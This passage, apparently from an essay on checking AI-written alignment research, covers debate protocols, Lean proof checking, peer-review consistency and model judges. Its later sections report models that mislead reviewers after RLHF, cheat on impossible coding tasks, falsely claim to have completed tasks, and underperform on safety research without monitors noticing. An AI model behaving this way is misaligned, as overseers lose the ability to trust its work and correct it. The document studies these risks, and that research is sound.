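For example, suppose a large number N is the product of two primes. Alice and Bob can both use quick tests to learn that N is not prime without finding its factors. Alice still claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor N, which may be practically impossible. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose the debate. In this case he could try to show the judge the result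 of the quick test, but many questions have no such shortcut.

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but the debate loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute. The software's developer would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

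The 2025 protocol still narrows the debate but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

Bob could give the assertion about each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The chances of error then add up to 100 percent, so his figures don't support the claim that N is prime. To beat him, Alice has to find a range where his figure is clearly wrong, but she cannot find the factors either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

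The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If N were prime, Bob could give the same 99.9 percent for each range, and Alice could show only that each figure was slightly too low. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend precisely on many imprecise claims. This seems right for alignment arguments, but it would exclude a long mathematical proof, where one false step can ruin the conclusion. A proof-checking kernel can accept such a proof because it checks each step instead of estimating whether the step is valid.

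An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probabilities of some parts given others), which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the mistake and fixed it by using the separate probability of each part instead. If they had written the original proof in Lean, the kernel would have rejected it, but they would still have had to find a better definition.

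### Experiments on debate

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 percent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them to support competing answers.

Later experiments used questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate one another, and human judges were right 84 percent of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, the judges were right 74 percent of the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, up from 60 percent without seeing the story or a debate. Weaker models acting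 as judges were right 76 percent of the time, up from 48 percent.

These are large improvements, but the stories contained the answers, and debaters could quote from the stories. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as both debaters and judges. Debate was better than a single adviser on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but without that advantage the results were mixed. In a dispute about a philosophical argument, the judge has usually read the same text as the debaters.

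Debate may also fail if the judge knows too little. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided the evaluation into small tasks and debated the relevant points.

### When the last claim turns on a word

The theorems about debate assume that a human judge can answer the small question left at the end of a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, which gives a fixed answer to each question. The debate then finds the answer that follows from those judgements. The theorems do not show that the judgements are right, or that another judge would share them.

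Suppose that two systems debate whether a medical chatbot has harmed a patient. After several rounds, they agree that the chatbot had the diagnosis, that it waited a day to tell the patient, and that the delay did not affect treatment. The remaining question is whether withholding the diagnosis for a day was itself a harm. A judge can read this question in a few seconds, but dividing it further will not help, and two judges might reasonably answer it differently.

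Debaters arguing about the Repugnant Conclusion could narrow their dispute within minutes to the mere addition principle, which philosophers have disagreed about for decades. Debate can shorten what a judge has to read, but it cannot make the remaining premise less controversial.

Debaters could still expose some bad conceptual arguments. Suppose an argument about shutdown uses "goal" in one line to mean whatever a system tends to bring about, and in another to mean something it consciously plans towards. An opponent can put the two lines side by side, and the judge can see that the meaning has changed without deciding which meaning is better.

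The estimator's probabilities also help here. If Bob gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that the delay was a harm, Alice cannot easily show that this is too high or too low. An argument that depends on the claim will then fail, which seems right when people have not agreed what "harm" covers. But many arguments in alignment theory depend on such words, so an honest prover might rarely be able to establish anything important.

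### A shared library of definitions

Debaters and designers could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on definitions in advance. Mathlib provides shared definitions for mathematics, and alignment researchers could build a similar library. It might include Turner's definition of power, Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility, and various definitions of harm. Authors could then state theorems in terms readers already know, so readers wouldn't have to learn twenty new definitions for one paper.

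Ammann describes plans that would provide part of the foundation. ARIA's programme is meant to produce common languages for modelling systems and stating specifications, along with a library of results about combining them. The plans include working out how to maintain these as an open-source commons after the funding ends in 2027. People could use the languages to write down a definition of harm, but they would still have to decide which definition to adopt.

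Repeated use would reveal some faults. Someone might try to prove that a safe agent exists and find that nothing can satisfy the definition of "safe". Others might find that two definitions of shutdown-friendly behaviour conflict, or that a theorem needs an unstated assumption. The library could also store test cases with each definition, including awkward ones such as Thorstad's Dreamland, where dividing one harmless outcome into many changes what most reward functions favour.

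Ammann mentions a type of specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Consider two AI controllers on an electricity grid, either of which can cause a blackout. Both do so at the same moment. If the first had done nothing, the second would still have caused the blackout, so the first added nothing to its probability:

P(blackout if the first acts) − P(blackout if the first does nothing) = 1 − 1 = 0

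The same is true of the second controller. Each meets the specification, yet the city loses power. Nearly everyone would agree that something has gone wrong, so this case would be a good test for the library. One repair is to treat the controllers as a single system and compare the outcome with what would happen if both did nothing. The difference is then 1, so the pair fails.

A case is less useful as a test when people disagree about the right answer. For example, a medical robot might watch a patient choke and do nothing. A definition of harm that compares the robot's behavior with doing nothing implies that it caused no harm. Some people would say the robot harmed the patient by failing to help, while others would say it did something wrong but did not cause the harm. Software can show what each definition implies, but people would still disagree about which result to record as correct.

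Frequent use could also make a poor definition look better than it is. Mathematicians can compare Mathlib's definitions with facts they already know. Proving more theorems about power in idealized agents shows theorists how the definition behaves, but not whether it describes trained networks. Turner's theorems became more general before Turner concluded that they were a poor guide to real systems. To test whether its definitions describe real systems, the library would have to link them to experiments, such as measurements of whether trained agents satisfy them.

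Reviewers would have a harder job than Mathlib's reviewers do. They could confirm that a definition compiles and passes the agreed tests, but if they admitted only one definition of harm, they would be taking a side. They could include several definitions under different names, with theorems about when those definitions agree. An engineer who certified the medical robot would then have to name the definition used, and a hospital could see whether that definition counted standing by as harm.

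## How well people and models check AI-written research

A kernel can check only what someone has written in a formal language. Other research, including most alignment research, needs a person or a model to read it. In September 2026 Gusev and Bernal Neira released the work that groups of AI agents had produced in a few weeks from little more than a topic and an instruction to make progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

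### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its peer review by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The committees disagreed on the other 43, so each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

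The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when its organizers repeated the test with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0 percent. Each committee accepted about 22.7 percent of the papers. If they had picked papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The committees therefore disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance. As in the earlier test, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

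Many of these papers were borderline, and if we count borderline decisions as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls to 16 percent. But for 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed among themselves and the two committees still reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

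The committees seem to have disagreed mostly about merit rather than mistakes. The organizers accepted any paper that either committee recommended, unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers for such flaws. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The other papers may still contain errors that both committees missed.

Cortes and Lawrence also used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate how much of a score reflects the reviewer's own opinion. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

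score = opinion all reviewers share + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but it would also include any mistake that all reviewers tend to make. They point out that consistent decisions need not be correct. For example, two committees that chose papers by the number of references in each would make identical but poor choices.

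They had no record of which papers deserved acceptance, so they used citations as a rough substitute. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

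### Models that grade ordinary-language proofs

Someone grading a proof has a clearer task, which is to find the first step that fails. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tested how well models do this on proofs that GPT-4o had written for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and for 200 university problems. Experts marked each proof as correct or identified its first wrong step. The models tried to match the experts, either by only reading the proof or by using FaithSieve, a system that adds checks in Lean.

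| GPT-5.4's method | Olympiad: correct or not | Olympiad: exact match | University: correct or not | University: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| FaithSieve | 93.7% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

An exact match means the model accepted a correct proof or found the right first error in a faulty one. GPT-5.4 gave the wrong verdict on 41 of the 350 olympiad proofs when reading on its own and on 22 with FaithSieve.

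FaithSieve works in five stages:

1. A model divides the proof into small steps and flags the ones that look suspicious.
2. For each step it selects, it writes out exactly what that step has to establish.
3. It translates this claim into Lean and scores how faithful the translation is.
4. If the score is high enough, a proof-search agent tries to prove the claim or refute it. A simpler program handles plain arithmetic.
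5. The system combines the evidence and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it.

The division into steps matters because a bad step can lead to a true conclusion. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which gives 1/4. Lean could prove that 16/64 = 1/4, but the proof would not justify the pupil's method. When Wang and colleagues removed the small steps, the share of exact matches on the olympiad problems fell to 60.9 percent, well below the result for reading alone.

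The fidelity score combines three ratings between 0 and 1:

fidelity = √(hypotheses × conclusion) × overall match

A translation that gets full marks for its conclusion and overall match but only 0.25 for its hypotheses scores √0.25, or 0.5. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the required score, exact matches fell to 70.9 percent, slightly worse than with reading alone. Evidence from Lean therefore did not help when the translations could differ from the proof.

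These results come from textbook and competition problems, which are usually much shorter than research papers. The olympiad set has no geometry or combinatorics. FaithSieve exactly matched the experts on all 40 linear algebra proofs, but on only 60 percent of the 30 proofs in convex analysis, the study of shapes and functions without dents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model's mistakes may be fewer but harder to find.

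### Rating philosophical arguments

Most philosophical questions have no answer key, but experts may still agree on whether an objection is good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it counts against that target, and how good it is overall. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

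One text contains a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because anyone can report a belief about what Bertie ought to do without sharing it. A better critique is that the second premise isn't purely factual, because saying that all her beliefs are true means saying, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it "excellent".

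To measure agreement more carefully, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. The instructions were to change a score only for a reason, and not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues compared everyone's scores with the group's final average, using a weighted average of the differences on the various scales:

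| Scores | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Each rater before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Each rater after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Even before the raters talked to each other, their scores were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. The comparison favours them somewhat, because their final scores went into the average. They are also a small group of researchers, several of whom built the dataset together, and philosophers with different training might agree less.

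Many of the raters' large disagreements began with different readings of a text, or different views about how much detail a critique needs. Discussion usually resolved them. In one case, the raters largely agreed on a critique's strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. Three large disagreements remained. In the first, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. The second was about how compelling a thought experiment was, and the third was about whether the original text already accounted for the objection.

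Some critiques are hard to rate because it is unclear what knowledge to assume. One text argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique is that the choice harms nobody, since a different child would otherwise have existed. Many people find this persuasive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to the principle behind it. The raters tried to weigh the critique's initial appeal against those objections, and did not always agree.

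By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The human ratings are noisy, so the dataset's creators estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85. The best models were still well below that in August, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach it in about a year.

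People agree much less about which argument is more persuasive. In a test reported in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who compared the same pair of arguments chose the same one only 56 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they had guessed. A language model agreed with the majority of the human judges 72 percent of the time. The test measured only what people preferred, so this does not mean that the model was better at recognizing sound arguments.

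On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was about 0.12 among the people judging persuasiveness and about 0.35 between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. Agreement on the philosophical critiques is not reported on this scale, but the correlations look higher, with an estimated ceiling of 0.85 for the critiques compared with a correlation of 0.59 between the NeurIPS committees' average final scores.

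This does not show that philosophy is easier to judge than machine learning. The raters had detailed instructions and judged one short objection at a time, whereas a conference reviewer weighs a whole paper's correctness, novelty and importance. The dataset also contains many very weak critiques, which are easy to tell apart from good ones and so raise the correlation. The proof graders' results are harder to compare with either, because they measure accuracy against the experts' verdicts rather than agreement between independent judges.

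### Wrong answers that look right

These studies leave out an important effect of training. Developers often train models to produce answers people approve of, so the models might learn to be convincing even when they are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to rate highly. People then had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Some answers were to questions about a long passage, and others were solutions to programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

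Reviewers with more time might have done better. Researchers who later examined the code also argued that bugs in the training setup explained much of the effect. The study is therefore a reason to look for this problem, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of its size.

Model judges can also overrate other models' work. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) examines 100 critiques from the same philosophical dataset, all of which the expert rater had scored at 0.1 or below. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, scored 29 percent of the model-written critiques at 0.9 or above, but only 10 percent of the human-written ones.

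One explanation is that Qwen treated fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality. Another is that the dataset included, by design, some model-written critiques that AI judges overrated. Either way, the model trained on expert ratings gave none of these weak critiques such a high score. Most of the improvement remained when the critiques were reworded, so the model had not just memorized the original phrasing.

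This is encouraging because it took only a few hundred rated critiques. But nearly all the ratings came from one expert, so a model that learns to match them may also learn that expert's mistakes. The next step would be to reward other models for writing critiques that this judge rates highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that those models would find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

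### Errors that nobody notices

The UK AI Security Institute's argument about automated alignment research starts from this kind of pressure. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people to decide whether the next generation is safe. The result is a safety case, an argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough to use. They assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the plan could still fail:

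1. People have to judge how a very capable system would behave from substitutes such as honesty tests, and their judgement on this question has systematic flaws.
2. Agents that learn from this judgement will repeat its flaws, and human reviewers will tend not to notice.
3. Even if every finding is right, people may misjudge how the findings depend on one another, and so become too confident when they combine them.
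4. People might use a dangerous system before later work exposes these mistakes.

Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer might check the questions carefully without looking at the filename. Future agents might use arguments that people cannot follow.

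Errors can spread if agents design the measures that other agents optimize. A flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relied on it, even if every experiment was done competently.

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29 percent of the time. They say many such errors are still easy to catch, but warn that this could change as agents take on tasks that are harder to verify. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed cases in which GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so.

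### Why more reviews may not help

A laboratory might respond by averaging many reviews of each safety argument. This works well for mistakes that reviewers make independently, but not for mistakes they share.

Suppose reviewers score an argument's strength out of ten. Each score contains a private error, which is different for every reviewer and has a standard deviation of 2 points. It also contains a shared error, with a standard deviation of 1 point, because the reviewers were all taught the same faulty assumption. If we average n reviews, the private errors partly cancel, but the shared error remains. The typical error of the average is:

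√(1² + 2²/n)

The reviewers can see how much their scores differ, but those differences reflect only their private errors. If they ignored the shared error, they would expect the average to be wrong by about 2/√n.

| Number of reviews | Error the reviewers would expect | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

With 100 reviews, the average is typically about five times less accurate than the reviewers think. Adding thousands more reviews would not reduce the error below 1 point. The NeurIPS scores have the same limitation, because Cortes and Lawrence's calculation cannot separate a paper's real quality from a mistake that affects every reviewer's score.

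Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. When Venturim and colleagues asked models whether Lean statements matched papers, each model gave nearly the same answers on every run. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may share training data and reward signals, and human reviewers may share biases and research methods.

The same problem can make a safety case unsound even if each piece of evidence is good. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how the system's behaviour arises. With some illustrative numbers, we can see how much this matters:

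1. Before reading the papers, people think the system is equally likely to be scheming or not.
2. Each favourable result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the results are independent, ten of them are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. The probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.
3. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming system would then pass the tests as often as a safe one.
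4. A scheming system could then produce ten favourable results almost only because the theory is wrong. Ten favourable results are therefore only about ten times as likely from a safe system, and the probability of scheming is about 9 percent.

The first estimate can be about 90 times too low even if every paper reports its experiments accurately and states its assumption clearly. The mistake is counting the same assumption as ten separate reasons for confidence.

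Some connections between papers are harder to find than a shared theory. Suppose that each of three papers has an even chance of being wrong, and that the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Checking every pair would miss the connection, because any two of the papers look independent. But the chance that all three are wrong is 1/4, not the 1/8 it would be if the three were independent.

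Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to select a few key papers. This would leave fewer connections to examine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. Debate and other methods that divide a question into smaller ones could help with individual judgements, but someone still has to combine the answers, and existing methods do not deal well with answers that are uncertain and connected.

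The argument shows how a safety case could fail without sabotage, but it does not estimate how often this would happen. The arithmetic of shared errors is sound. It is less certain that AI-written mistakes will be harder to catch than human ones after review, and there is still little evidence for this claim. One experiment Bowkis and colleagues propose would test it directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI help.

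### The debate over a "minimal viable product"

Researchers had been arguing about whether people could check AI-written alignment research since at least 2022. That year, Jan Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a system aligned and capable enough to help find better methods, though not a permanent solution. Leike later claimed in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research, "including alignment research", is easier to check than to produce.

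The discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post linking to the proposal, began with the objection that if developers select research that looks promising to a reviewer, they will also select research that fools the reviewer. On this view, once the system is optimizing for the reviewer's approval, checking its research is no easier than producing it.

Another commenter answered that the difficulty of checking work depends on the subject. In mathematics and much of physics and computer science, people can recognize good work far more easily than they can produce it. Other subjects depend on complicated judgements, and checking work in them is not much easier than producing it. The commenter placed alignment somewhere in the middle and said that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others.

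The first commenter agreed that subjects differ, but thought checking is easy in mathematics and physics simply because people have found precise formulations of the important concepts, which alignment researchers have not yet done. The reply was that people can recognize a good formulation more easily than they can invent one, so AI systems might help supply the missing ones.

Both have a point, because alignment research includes experiments, whose code and statistics people can check, as well as theories that depend on disputed concepts. But that does not justify handing all of it over to AI, because a safety case may depend on the part that is hardest to check.

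### Counting convincing proposals

In one exchange, participants in the discussion tried to make the danger more precise. Suppose that, among all possible documents of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. A system that picks one of the promising proposals at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works, which is effectively zero. To do better, the system needs some tendency towards the truth beyond producing proposals that look promising.

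More time for review would reduce the number of bad proposals that look good. One commenter suggested, purely for illustration, that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might pass the quick checks used in training, 2²⁰⁰ might convince a leading researcher after a month of thought, and 2¹⁵⁰ might still look good after five years. Even among those last proposals, the bad ones would vastly outnumber the good ones.

The commenter who had placed alignment in the middle replied that the same calculation applies to people, and seems to imply that almost any convincing proposal by a human researcher is wrong, however skilled the reviewers. The answer was that people have some access to their own thinking, so they can partly judge how they reached a proposal as well as the proposal itself, whereas an AI system might reason very differently from the explanation it gives.

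The reply about human researchers is strong. Like the counting arguments that Turner came to reject, this calculation treats every option as equally likely. But nobody finds proposals by choosing documents at random, and which proposals a system writes depends on its training. The calculation does show that developers need some reason beyond a reviewer's approval to think the system is aiming at the truth.

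The same commenter thought that reviewers' time makes a big difference. In the commenter's view, fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short, but good work may soon become easier when well-informed critics have a long time to look for holes. Nobody in the discussion had measurements to support this, and the participants in Wen's study had only minutes.

### How much checking is enough

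Leike thought it was probably false that people can avoid accepting any bad proposals, even if they reject many good ones in the process. Rejecting good proposals is acceptable here because the system can always produce more. Leike was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, because an assistant could point out flaws that people would miss on their own.

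One commenter doubted that people would be careful enough for this to work, because they so easily believe flawed informal arguments. The commenter expected people to adopt bad proposals too readily, whereas someone else had suggested that if checking is hard, researchers will struggle to get even a good proposal adopted. Even if people learned to distrust their first impressions and kept looking for flaws, they would still have to decide when to stop and run the system.

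This question has no general answer, but accepting a bad proposal can do more harm than rejecting a good one. A laboratory that loses a good proposal has lost time and can ask for another, whereas a bad proposal that passes review may lead it to use a dangerous system. It therefore makes sense to keep checking well after a proposal has become convincing, though competition between companies could make this difficult.

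Another commenter suggested avoiding part of the problem by training a system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for work that reviewers like. People make honest mistakes, but they usually don't choose proposals for their power to mislead. A good imitator could speed up research without adding pressure to mislead reviewers. But it would also copy mistakes that researchers share. One trained on alignment research written before 2023, for example, might well have repeated the claim that coherence theorems rule out incomplete preferences.
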